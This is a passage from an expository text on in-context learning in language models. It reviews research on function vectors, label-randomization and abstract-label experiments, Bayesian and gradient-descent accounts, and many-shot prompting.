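A user can also ask for a capital city with an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city". In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions lead to the same representation as examples. They had a large Llama model write instructions for about 50 tasks and built function vectors from the five best instructions for each. To score the attention heads, they needed prompts that gave no information about the task, so they used random text, passages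 from Wikipedia or instructions for other tasks.

In the best models, vectors from instructions raised accuracy without examples from below 20% to above 50%. But they came mostly from different heads than the vectors from examples. The 20 highest-scoring heads for instructions and the 20 for examples had seven in common in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. This overlap isn't accidental, since two random sets of 20 from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 heads on average. The choice of instruction heads hardly depended on the length of the instructions or the type of uninformative text, so measurement noise is unlikely to explain the difference between the two sets.

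The heads for instructions also depend more on how a model was trained than the heads for examples do. In OLMo-2, a family of open models released at several stages of training, vectors from examples worked at every stage. Vectors from instructions were weaker in the base model and improved after fine-tuning on instructions and then on human preferences.

Adding both vectors at once usually gave better results than adding either alone. The two vectors could carry different information, but part of the benefit comes from making a larger change to the hidden state, because in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well.

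#### The same task in another format

Examples of the same task can give different vectors when their formats differ. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on seven relations, such as antonyms and cause and effect. They presented each relation as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. The function vector for a relation from open questions was nearly perpendicular to the one from multiple-choice questions.

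The two formats may still share a representation of the relation. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same format had an average cosine of 0.90, even across different relations. If the format accounts for about 90% of a vector's squared length, the relation accounts for at most about 10%. Vectors from two formats would then have a cosine of only about 0.1 even if they represented the relation identically.

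But the large part that belongs to the format does affect the output. In one test, a prompt gave three antonym pairs, two translations into French, and then the word "salty". Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French word and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. Opiełka and colleagues tried to push the model towards antonyms with function vectors and with what they call concept vectors, which they built from heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts had the same relation, whatever the format. The table shows the token whose probability rose most.

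| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet", by 56 points | "sweet", by 49 points |
| Open questions, French | "su", by 31 points | "sweet", by 54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, by 53 points | "sweet", by 35 points |

("Su" is probably the start of "sucré", French for "sweet".) Over many prompts, the effect of concept vectors was more consistent across formats but usually smaller, and they did almost nothing in prompts without examples. The two methods' top 20 heads also had only zero to four in common in each of the four models. These models therefore have a representation that stays the same across formats, but it is not the main one that makes them perform the task.

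Moving head outputs from prompts in one format to prompts in another still identified the same function-vector heads. Changing the format thus changes what these heads output, while switching from examples to instructions mostly changes which heads the model uses. Format alone can't explain Davidson and colleagues' result.

### When and where the task appears

All these vectors come from the end of the prompt, but Li, Campbell and colleagues (*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, 2025) tracked how Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights represented the task throughout the prompt. Each example had the form "Q: true A: false", so the same markers ("Q", "A", the colons and the line break) appeared in every task.

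At each of these markers, they trained a linear probe to identify from the hidden state which of 14 tasks the prompt contained. They also inserted that state at the same marker in a prompt without examples and checked whether the model performed the task, as Hendel and colleagues had done with the last arrow.

After one complete example, the probe could identify the task almost perfectly at every marker. Differences in vocabulary between the tasks made this easier, but accuracy stayed high for tasks that used the same words. But the inserted states worked almost only when they came from the colon just before an answer. The usable representation forms there, is mostly absent during the next question, and forms again at the next colon, rather than building up gradually as a single state that lasts through the prompt.

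Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that a single state from one of the other markers isn't enough to make the model start the task in an empty prompt. They call the information at those markers inert, but the model may still use it when the prompt contains examples, because attention could carry it from the earlier markers to the last colon. One way to test this would be to remove the task information from those markers in a prompt with examples and check whether a working vector still forms at the last colon.

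### What a single vector leaves out

This method worked poorly on two of the 14 tasks, which were to count the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. The models got much better at counting with more examples, but vectors taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of that accuracy. Counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, and one state at one layer may not be able to restart that process.

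Tasks with several parts caused a similar problem. For example, when the answer had to contain an antonym followed by the result of a different task, the vector from the colon supported only the first part. The vectors for later parts formed at the commas between the answers, but inserting the states from the commas alone did not fully restore those parts. However, one vector was enough for some longer answers that followed a single rule.

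#### Schema and binding

A prompt could list invented facts such as "Tim → basketball" and later ask about Tim. The model then has to learn from the prompt both that the task is to name a sport and that Tim goes with basketball. *Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) calls the kind of task a schema and each pairing a binding, and tests whether they can be moved separately.

For the schema, Kim took the output of a late feed-forward network from a prompt that paired names with foods and inserted it into a prompt that paired names with sports. The probability of food words rose in every trial. For the binding, Kim took the whole hidden state from a prompt that paired Tim with basketball and inserted it into one that paired him with tennis. Kim did this at layer 22 of 24 in OPT-1.3B, a small open model. "Basketball" became the most probable word in 62% of trials.

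Kim concludes that schema and binding are separate mechanisms and that the schema transfers more reliably. The two success rates don't support that comparison, because the schema test counted a small shift towards food words as success, while the binding test required one particular word to rank first. As with the late-layer patches in graph tracing, the moved state contains a nearly finished answer as well as the kind of task. Kim attributes most failures to copying from the wrong example, but this is based on eight of 11 cases. The preprint also reports success rates of 83% for answers the model already found likely and 42% for unlikely ones, but reverses these figures elsewhere.

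Zhou has better evidence that the pairings stay outside the vector. In a stricter test than adding an average vector, Zhou replaced the entire final state for a question about one list with the state for a question about a fact at a different position in another list. The models then usually gave the fact at that new position in their own list (80.9% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 72.0% in Gemma-3-4B and 51.3% in Llama-3.1-8B).

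At that depth, the state therefore specifies which entry to read, while the entry itself remains in the states of the earlier words. Only later layers bring the content to the last position, where Kim's patch picked up "basketball". A vector that only specifies which entry to read would be useless in a prompt without the list. An antonym vector doesn't need a list, because the model's weights already contain the pairs.

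### How straight a path the hidden states follow

Task vectors describe the state at one token. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, a January 2026 study of Gemma-2-27B, instead measures the path the states follow from token to token at a given layer. If the path is straight, the model could in principle roughly predict the next state by continuing in the direction of the last step.

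With xₖ as the hidden state at token k, the step to the next token is vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ. The curvature is the angle between two successive steps:

cₖ = arccos(vₖ · vₖ₊₁ / (‖vₖ‖ ‖vₖ₊₁‖))

The angle between successive steps is 0° for states at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), and 90° for states at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Unrelated states of equal length in thousands of dimensions would give about 120°, so a path can be fairly smooth even when its angle is well above zero. The study averages the angles over a sequence and defines straightening as the average at the first layer minus the average at a deeper layer. A positive value means the path is straighter at the deeper layer.

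| Text | Comparison | Path in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | Real against shuffled order | Much straighter in real order |
| Random walk on a 36-word grid | Long against short context | Straighter |
| Walk with four words for each place | Long against short context | Straighter, even for unseen word pairs |
| Country and capital: question | Later against earlier examples | Less straight after the first example, then steady |
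| Country and capital: line break and "A:" | Later against earlier examples | Steadily straighter |
| Country and capital: answer | Later against earlier examples | No change |
| Riddles: list of choices | Eight examples against none | Straighter |
| Riddles: answer | Eight examples against none | Less straight |

Straightening grows with context when the model continues a walk. In tasks made of separate questions and answers, it grows only in the parts that follow a fixed format. The answers showed no consistent straightening in the other question-and-answer tasks either, such as counting colours or choosing the last of five words. The result for stories compares two word orders at the same length, so it doesn't show whether straightening grows with context.

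#### What the straighter paths could mean

On the grid, the study tested five context lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens and found a correlation of 0.99 between straightening and the scores of valid next words. With five points, though, any two quantities that rise steadily will be strongly correlated. The finding also holds for three other measures of shape. One of them, Menger curvature, had to agree because the study calculates it from the same angle, as 2 sin(c/2). The other two are more independent and show that the path occupies fewer dimensions and stretches further along one of them.

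In one condition, the test walk had already appeared once near the start of the context. This made almost no difference to the path or the predictions, which the study treats as a sign that the model doesn't rely on copying alone. But after about 1,000 tokens on this grid, most single steps have already appeared many times, so one earlier appearance of a five-word walk would barely help a circuit that copies single steps.

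Better predictions could also cause the straightening rather than result from it. If a state contains part of the next word's vector, it lies closer to the next state. For unrelated word vectors, adding half of the next word's vector to each state reduces the angle from 120° to about 100°. This would explain why the path straightens on the grid and in fixed formats, where the next word becomes easier to predict. The study looked at prompts that the model answered correctly, so this would explain the unchanged answers only if the predicted answer appears after the middle layers.

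The study concludes that in-context learning isn't a single process and that models use different mechanisms depending on the structure of the task. Task vectors make this plausible, because neither copying steps nor a map of neighbours would turn "clean" into "dirty". Straightening is weaker evidence. Unchanged curvature shows that the model can learn a task without straightening its path through the answer, but not what the model does instead. Nobody changed the curvature to see whether the predictions would change too, and the measurements come from one family of models.

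### Refinement or greater certainty

More examples could change a task vector's direction so that it represents the task more precisely. Or the direction could already be right after one or two examples, and further examples might only increase the model's confidence in the task. In the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, examples and steering vectors both add to the log-odds of a behaviour, so a longer vector could have the same effect as more examples.

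Li and colleagues extracted vectors from hidden states after the model had read 0 to 32 examples. In 12 of the 14 tasks, vectors taken after more examples restored more accuracy in prompts without examples. They restored a roughly constant share of the accuracy that the model had with the examples themselves, so the vectors improved about as fast as the model did. This result is consistent with either explanation.

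The length and similarity of the vectors are more informative, but they differ between models. In Gemma 3, vectors for the same task became more alike and usually shorter as the number of examples grew. This fits the idea that additional examples refine the vector by averaging out chance differences between them. The shortening is hard to explain as a stronger push in the same direction, which would make the vector longer. In some Qwen3 models, however, the vectors became longer and more varied. The vectors also settled after fewer examples for some tasks than for others.

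To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could take a function vector after two examples, multiply it by different factors, and compare its effect with that of a vector taken after 32 examples. If some factor closes the gap between their effects, the additional examples mostly made the vector stronger; otherwise, they changed what it represents. Davidson and colleagues found that doubling a vector sometimes helps as much as adding a different one, which suggests that strength will account for at least part of the gap in some models.

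## How to tell a newly learned task from a recalled one

A function vector can turn "clean" into "dirty" only because the model learned that pair in pretraining. But in graph tracing, the 16 words can form about 2.6 trillion four-by-four grids, so the model can't have memorized the one in the prompt. Most prompts fall between these cases, and you can't tell from a correct answer how much the model recalled and how much it took from the examples.

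Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguish task recognition from task learning in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. In task recognition, a model identifies a familiar task from the examples and applies what it learned about that task in pretraining. In task learning, it learns a mapping from inputs to labels that only the examples supply.

A model that only recognizes tasks needs to see what the inputs look like and which labels exist, but not which label goes with which input:

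p(y | x, matched pairs) = p(y | x, inputs and labels listed separately)

A model that recalls a known task instead of learning it from the examples would give the same answer to a prompt of film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative", regardless of which reviews had which label. Researchers can test this by changing the labels.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, ran this test on six models, ranging from 774 million weights to the 175 billion of GPT-3. They used 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Each prompt contained 16 examples, with either their correct labels or labels picked at random from the same set.

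Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all models. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Examples with random labels still generally worked better than no examples. On nine of the datasets, Min and colleagues also changed other features of the examples.

| Change to the examples | Typical effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Inputs replaced by sentences from unrelated text | 3 to 16 points lower |
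| Labels replaced by random English words | 5 to 16 points lower |
| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | About as bad as no examples, or worse |

(The figures for random words come from models that predicted the label from the text. When the researchers had models predict the text from each possible label instead, the drop was at most 2 points.)

The models therefore gained mostly from seeing the kind of text, the possible answers and the format, rather than from seeing each text paired with its correct answer. They may still be able to learn a pairing from examples, but this task hardly required it because they had already learned what "positive" meant.

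Random labels are also weak evidence against the labels' usual meaning. With two possible labels, about half of the 16 examples are still labeled correctly, and the wrong labels follow no rule. When every label was wrong, GPT-J's classification score fell by nearly 10 points, though it stayed above its score without examples. The averages also hide some large effects, such as a drop of almost 14 points for GPT-J with random labels on one set of financial sentences.

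Min and colleagues conclude that their models did not learn new tasks from the prompt if "learning" means capturing the pairing shown in the examples, but that they did if it includes adapting to the format and the kind of text.

### Abstract labels

To test whether models can learn a pairing between inputs and labels, Pan and colleagues replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols. A prompt might mark hateful tweets with 1 and other tweets with 0, without describing the task. They chose at random which replacement stood for which label in each prompt, so a model couldn't benefit from any association between "0" and "negative" in its training texts.

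The study compared abstract labels with correct and random ones on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion weights. With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of examples, and even the smallest GPT-3 model was about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With abstract labels, more examples barely helped small models but helped large ones a lot. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to match their accuracy with correct labels.

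The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at detecting hateful tweets shows this pattern:

| Examples | Random labels | Abstract labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56% | 55% | 59% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% | 64% |
| 32 | 57% | 64% | 66% |

GPT-3 answered only 150 questions per dataset, so each of these values could easily be off by about four points. The averages over all 16 datasets are more reliable. On tweets about atheism, GPT-3 did better with 32 examples with abstract labels (51%) than with 32 correctly labeled ones (37%), perhaps because the ordinary words used as labels suggested a different question from the intended one.

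When labels are abstract, such as 0 and 1, a model can't do the task by relying only on what the label words mean. But two labels can be assigned in just two ways, so the prompt needs to supply only one bit of information. A model could recognize from the tweets that the task is about hate speech, which it knows from pretraining, and then learn only which label means hateful. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning might be an advanced form of recognition. Their results also fit this possibility, since abstract labels worked better for sentiment, a simple and familiar distinction, than for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

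The ability to recall a known task and the ability to learn a new one may interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured both at different stages of pretraining and found that they compete. In-context learning was worse where the competition was stronger, though this correlation alone doesn't show that competition causes the poorer results. They also combined two small models adaptively, and the pair outperformed a model more than twice as large.

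Newer models have since replaced all the ones in the label tests. Pan and colleagues found that the gap in performance between correct and random labels widened with model size and the number of examples, so random labels would probably hurt a leading model of 2026 more than they hurt GPT-3. Large models had also begun to follow swapped labels by 2023. Some tests of newer models use material that only the prompt can supply. A Gemini model translated Kalamang from a grammar in its prompt, and GPT-6.1-Terra used the order of words in an unfamiliar walk to find a word two steps away. Both results are hard to explain if the models only recognized a stored task.

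### In-context learning as a choice between known tasks

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) describe how a model could use examples without learning anything new from them. They assume that each training text has a hidden "concept" that shapes the whole text, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. To predict the next word, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. Examples in a prompt also share a concept, so the model can infer it in the same way.

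The model's prediction is then an average over all the concepts it knows, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

Suppose a model has learned two tasks, naming a country's capital and naming its largest city. Before any examples, it gives the capital task a probability of 0.2, so the odds of that task are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Suppose that under either task it gives that task's correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the other task's answer 0.1.

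"Turkey → Ankara" is nine times as probable under the capital task as under the largest-city task, because Turkey's largest city is Istanbul. By Bayes' rule, this example multiplies the odds of the capital task by 9. "France → Paris" fits both tasks equally well, so it leaves the odds unchanged. The last column gives the probability of "Ottawa" if the prompt then ends with "Canada →".

| Example added | Odds of the capital task | Its probability | Probability of "Ottawa" |
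|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| France → Paris | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Turkey → Ankara | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Morocco → Rabat | 20.25 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Brazil → Brasília | 182.25 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The model gets much better at the task without learning any new capitals. Bigelow and colleagues' formula for tipping points describes the same kind of updating.

#### Why the account implies selection

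Bayes' rule multiplies a task's prior odds, so no number of examples can raise a probability that starts at zero. The model in the example gives zero prior probability to a random pairing of countries with cities, such as "Turkey → Lima" and "Morocco → Oslo". Given such a prompt, it can only shift probability toward whichever of its two tasks fits less badly. Xie and colleagues build this limit into their theory by assuming that the prompt's concept is one the model has already learned.

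Under that assumption, they prove that predictions become optimal as the number of examples grows, even though prompts look unlike training texts. A prompt may jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, which an ordinary biography doesn't do, and each jump gives the model slightly misleading evidence. The proof requires each example to provide enough evidence about the concept to outweigh these jumps. Longer examples provide more evidence, which can come from the inputs as well as the labels. This could explain why random labels did so little harm, since a list of film reviews already suggests the task.

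Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, reach a similar conclusion with a different theory. If the training data is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model can pick up these tasks efficiently from a prompt, more by identifying them than by learning them.

Neither theory requires the model to have a built-in procedure for Bayesian inference. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, a 2026 analysis, gives the standard argument for the case of a finite set of tasks. Pretraining rewards a model for assigning high probability to the actual next word, and the Bayesian average does this best on a mixture of tasks. A model trained perfectly on unlimited data would therefore make the same predictions as the Bayesian average, however its layers computed them.

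#### Unseen concepts

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial dataset of 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in total, generated from five concepts. Transformers trained on it did better when prompts had more examples and when the examples were longer. At the smallest vocabulary size, with 64 examples, a 4-layer model reached about 60% accuracy and a 16-layer model about 85%. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five new concepts.

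This failure is what we would expect if the model were choosing between known tasks. But training on only five concepts does little to teach a model how to handle a sixth. Ordinary pretraining includes far more tasks, which might teach a model a procedure that also works for new ones. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes work in which transformers imitated the Bayesian predictor and also generalized to kinds of functions absent from their training.

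The Bayesian account is compatible with a model learning new pairs from its prompt. It has the model select from a set of known tasks, but doesn't specify the set's size, so the set may be very broad. If it includes "repeat whichever city the prompt gave for this country", the model can learn a new pair from a prompt with "Turkey → Lima".

### Learning a function from numbers

Researchers can control which tasks appear in a model's training data by training small transformers from scratch on artificial data. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg and colleagues (2022) used prompts made of pairs of an input x (a list of numbers) and an output y. In the simplest case, y is a linear function of x, meaning a weighted sum of its entries. Each prompt uses new weights, which the transformer has to infer from the pairs.

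For example, if the input (1, 0) gives 3 and the input (0, 1) gives −2, the function's weights must be 3 and −2. The output for (2, 1) is then 2 × 3 − 2 = 4. The transformers learned to make such predictions for linear functions, decision trees and small neural networks. Since a linear function's weights can take any value, recalling a stored function isn't enough, although the procedure for finding the weights does come from training.

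#### Gradient descent inside the model

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek et al., 2022) and *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) propose that this procedure may be gradient descent. The transformer's layers would use it to reduce the error of a small model that exists only in the hidden states, while the transformer's own weights stay fixed.

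For a function with one weight w, a step is

w ← w + η Σᵢ (yᵢ − w xᵢ) xᵢ

Here η is the step size. If the pairs are (1, 3) and (2, 6), η is 0.1 and w starts at 0, the first step gives w = 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5. The next two steps give 2.25 and 2.625, so each step halves the distance to the correct weight of 3.

An attention head could carry out such a step. After the first step from zero, the prediction for a new input x is

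prediction = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

This is a sum of the known outputs, each multiplied by how well its input matches the new one. Attention computes the same sum, with xᵢ as the key, x as the query and yᵢ as the value, if we leave out the softmax, which turns the matches into weights that sum to one. Later layers could take further steps.

The algebra shows that a transformer can learn this way, but it doesn't show that large language models do so when they classify tweets. Several methods also give nearly the same predictions on linear functions, so accurate answers alone aren't enough to tell which one a model uses.

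#### Recall and learning in the same model

Recall and learning can also work together. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, trained small transformers on outputs of the form

y = w · Φ(x) + noise

Φ is a complicated function that is the same in every prompt, so the transformer can store it in its weights. The linear weights w change with every prompt, so the transformer has to infer them from the examples. The best strategy is to compute Φ(x) for each input and then fit a linear function to the results.

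The trained transformers came close to the best possible accuracy. Guo and colleagues used probes to find the values of Φ(x) in the lower layers, and the upper layers did the linear fitting. The researchers then bypassed the lower layers and gave the upper layers a new linear problem through a newly trained input layer. The upper layers could solve it almost optimally.

This design separates the two abilities more clearly than label tests do, because the researchers know exactly which part of the task stayed constant during training. A language model that sorts tweets into 0 and 1 may work similarly, using what it learned in training to recognize hateful text and the examples in its context to learn which number to give it. For a commercial model, though, outside researchers don't know exactly which part of the task it learned in training.

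### How many tasks it takes to generalize

A transformer trained on linear functions could still rely on recall if it had seen only a few of them. Suppose it trained on two functions, with weights 1 and 5, and then gets a prompt generated with a weight of 2. A memorizing predictor averages the two known weights according to how well each fits the examples:

share of wᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

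Here σ² is the variance of the noise. A generalizing predictor allows any weight. If weights vary around zero with variance τ², the best estimate is a method called ridge regression:

w = Σⱼ xⱼyⱼ / (Σⱼ xⱼ² + σ²/τ²)

With σ² = 1, τ² = 10 and examples that all happen to be (1, 2), the two predictors estimate these weights:

| Examples | Memorizing | Generalizing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 1.001 | 1.90 |
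| 10 | 1.00 | 1.98 |

More examples bring the generalizing predictor closer to 2, while the memorizing predictor becomes more confident in the wrong answer. A transformer's predictions on unfamiliar functions therefore show which strategy it uses.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós and colleagues (2023) varied the number of functions in training. With few functions, their transformers behaved like the memorizing predictor. Above a threshold, they came close to ridge regression and could handle new functions. This is surprising because the memorizing predictor is the best one for the training data whenever the number of functions is finite. The transformers generalized by falling short of that optimum, so the argument about perfect pretraining doesn't fully describe them.

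*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) found four strategies in transformers trained on sequences generated from a limited set of rules. Each rule set fixed probabilities for the next token based on the current one. The models either retrieved a rule learned in training or inferred one from the prompt, in each case using the frequencies of either single tokens or pairs. Which strategy dominated depended on the number of rules, the length of training and the length of the prompt.

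*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains such changes as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Memorizing fits the training data better, but it becomes more complex with each task the model has to store, while the generalizing strategy does not. A model may therefore generalize early in training and switch to memorizing once the gain in accuracy outweighs the added complexity. The switch happens later when there are more tasks. The same model can thus pass a test of new tasks early in training and fail it later.

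The mix of training tasks matters as well as their number. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) examines training distributions with heavier tails, in which extreme cases are more common. According to its theory, heavier tails help a model select the right task under unfamiliar conditions but make it generalize worse when training data is limited. Experiments on numerical tasks support the theory. There is no agreed way to count the tasks in a language model's training text, so it is unclear whether language models are above or below any threshold in the number of tasks.

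### Tasks built from arbitrary symbols

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested large language models on artificial data instead of small transformers trained for the purpose. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, which all date from 2023 or 2024. The nine tasks included judging whether a binary string has an even number of zeros, whether one string is another one reversed, and whether a series of moves leads out of a maze.

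Programs generated the data, mostly from arbitrary symbols, so the models could gain little from knowing ordinary language. A prompt contained up to 100 examples, with or without a description of the task. De Wynter also gave 5% of the cases wrong labels, so a model that had learned the rule would score about 95%, and a clearly higher score would suggest that it had memorized the data. The main results cover 1.89 million predictions per model.

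Accuracy generally rose with more examples and peaked at 50 to 100. The table compares this accuracy with that of the best of three conventional learning methods on the five tasks where a comparison is available.

| Task | Best language model | Best average over the models | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of zeros | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| Finding a pattern in a string | 96% | 94% | 87% |
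| Reversed string | 77% | 61% | 72% |
| Stack operations | 92% | 73% | 72% |
| Checking a vending machine's balance | 94% | 81% | 84% |

The conventional methods were trained on 2,000 cases, 20 times as many as the longest prompt contained, so the language models' results are more impressive than they look from the averages. But results varied widely between closely related tasks, and when the language models had to calculate the vending machine's balance themselves, they averaged at most 16% and hardly improved with more examples.

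Part of the improvement probably comes from learning the answer format rather than the rule, which fits what Min and colleagues found about format. With two examples and no description, the models averaged 9% on completing a path through a maze, far below the 50% that guessing would give. Many answers to prompts like these were in the wrong format, which de Wynter counted as errors. With 100 examples, the average was 77%.

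When de Wynter replaced the task description with random words, accuracy started low but came close to normal with enough examples, so examples can largely make up for a missing description. But GPT-4o's average accuracy was at least as high as usual when every example in the prompt had a negative label. Such examples can't show how positive cases differ from negative ones, so the model must have got that from the description or from pretraining.

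#### What counts as learning

de Wynter uses a definition adapted from the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A model has learned a task if its error stays below a fixed limit with high probability, even on test data from a different distribution than the examples. To check this, de Wynter made the test data progressively less like the examples, for instance by changing the size of the mazes. Accuracy fell most with chain-of-thought prompts, in which the model writes out steps before it answers. These were also the best prompts for four of the nine tasks. de Wynter concludes that in-context learning is formally a kind of learning, but not a robust one, because models pick up statistical regularities of the prompt rather than the underlying rule.

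This definition is stricter than the usual one in PAC theory, which tests a learner on data from the same distribution as its training examples. The conventional methods also got worse on shifted data in every task except the one about zeros, so by this standard they mostly failed to learn. The results are good evidence that the models hadn't worked out general rules, but they don't show that the models only recalled known tasks. The study excluded models that produce long written reasoning by default, which de Wynter expects to do better but have similar weaknesses.

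### New combinations of familiar parts

A task can be new as a whole while each of its parts is familiar. If a prompt contains "dog → CHIEN, cat → CHAT, house →", the answer is "MAISON", the French word for "house" in capital letters. Even if this exercise never occurred in training, the model can already translate into French and capitalize words. Its answer would be the same whether it recognized these two tasks and applied one after the other or learned a new task from the examples.

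Xie and colleagues suggest that such combinations could let models go beyond the concepts in their training data. A model that had seen only some pairings of content and form might still handle the others if it had learned general operations such as copying and reordering. In Bayesian terms, a model that knew 100 operations could select from 10,000 ordered pairs of them, and this would still be selection even though most of the pairs had never appeared in training.

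Counting the alternatives is therefore more informative than asking whether a task is new. Choosing between two assignments of abstract labels takes one bit of information, choosing one of 10,000 pairs of operations takes about 13, and choosing one arrangement of 16 words on a grid takes about 41. The more bits the prompt has to supply, the less plausible it is that the model had already stored the answer.

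But a high count doesn't show that the model learned the procedure from the prompt. A model that copies earlier steps gets the neighbours of "apple" from the prompt, but it learned to copy during pretraining. Because the weights are fixed, the model always relies on some procedure from training, whether it is as narrow as naming capitals or as general as fitting a linear function.

Researchers could measure how general a model's skill is by training models on many combinations of operations and leaving others out. If a model needed no more examples in its prompt for the missing combinations than for those it had trained on, it would be treating the operations as separate parts. If it needed many more, it would have stored much of its skill as whole tasks. The experiment requires control over the training data, so for now researchers can run it only on models they train themselves.

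## What hundreds or thousands of examples add

With abstract labels, GPT-3's accuracy was still rising at 32 examples, but its prompts had room for few more. A labelled question from TREC, a common dataset, takes about 23 tokens, so GPT-3's context window held about 90 of them. A million-token window holds about 44,000.

Research on prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples grew mainly out of two studies from 2024. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al.) found that Google's Gemini 1.5 did better at both classification and text generation with many-shot prompts than with few-shot ones. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi et al.) mostly used small open models, which made it possible to change how the examples interact inside the model.

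### Why more examples could help

A few examples can leave out part of the task. Suppose a function squares its input but never returns more than 100. The inputs 3, 5 and 8 give 9, 25 and 64, just as plain squaring would, and only an input above 10 reveals the limit. If 5% of inputs are above 10, a random set of ten examples will include none of them about 60% of the time, while a set of 100 will include none about 0.6% of the time. If many-shot prompts work for this reason, new examples should help much more than repeats of old ones, and tasks with many labels or special cases should gain the most.

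More examples also average out errors. Suppose there are two possible labels, a quarter of the labels in the prompt are wrong, and the model follows the majority of the relevant examples. It will be right 75% of the time with one relevant example, 84% with three and 95% with nine. A model that averages like this should tolerate corrupted examples better in longer prompts.

When a task contradicts pretraining, the examples have to outweigh what the model already expects. In the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, starting log-odds of −6 gave a tipping point of 36 examples. With the same strength of evidence, starting log-odds of −20 would move the tipping point to 400, more examples than a few-shot prompt contains. A sign of this would be a model that ignores swapped labels after ten examples but follows them after several hundred, while its accuracy with ordinary labels hardly changes.

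A large set of examples is also more likely to contain one that closely resembles the new input, and the model can copy its answer. In that case, a few well-chosen examples should work about as well as thousands of random ones. The examples wouldn't need to affect one another's hidden states, because the model would only have to find the right one when it answers.

### Sorting texts into many categories

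Bertsch and colleagues had language models sort short texts, such as questions to a bank, from five datasets with 6 to 151 categories each. Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised the accuracy of a Llama-2 model with seven billion weights by 37 points on average. The table shows the best accuracy that two versions of this model reached with any number of examples. For the last column, a search program picked the training examples that shared the most words with each new text.

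| Dataset | Labels | Random examples, 4,000-token window | Random examples, 80,000-token window | Similar examples, 4,000-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 82% | 90% | 91% |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61% | 77% | 79% |
| NLU | 68 | 77% | 88% | 90% |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56% | 88% | 93% |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 61% | 89% | 88% |

The longer window helped most on the two datasets with the most labels, as expected if the model needs to see more of the mapping. Ten examples can show at most 10 of the 151 labels in Clinic-150, while 1,000 random ones show nearly all of them. But a short prompt of similar examples did about as well as a long prompt of random ones, which suggests that the model copies from similar examples. The search program that chose the similar examples had the whole training set of 5,000 to 19,000 examples to draw on, more than any single prompt contained. The advantage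 of similar examples also shrank as prompts grew. On Banking-77, it fell from 51.5 points with one example to 4.9 with 1,500, presumably because a large random set usually contains some similar examples.

Bertsch and colleagues then limited the attention between examples by dividing the prompt into blocks and letting each example attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block. The new text could still attend to every example. On Banking-77, blocks of 50 examples preserved 95% of the accuracy of full attention. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that long prompts help mainly because the model can find relevant examples when it answers, not because it works out a better rule as it reads.

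That conclusion needs qualification. With blocks of 50, the last example can still draw on 199 others, about twice as many as a GPT-3 prompt held. With blocks of fewer than ten, accuracy fell almost to zero. Sorting 1,169 examples from Clinic-150 by label also lowered a Llama-2 model's accuracy by 26 points, although every example was still available to copy. An example's hidden state apparently becomes useful for copying only if examples with other labels come shortly before it.

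This kind of copying resembles an induction circuit that matches similar texts instead of identical tokens. It also suits tasks with many labels better than a task vector does, since a single vector would have to encode all 151 categories.

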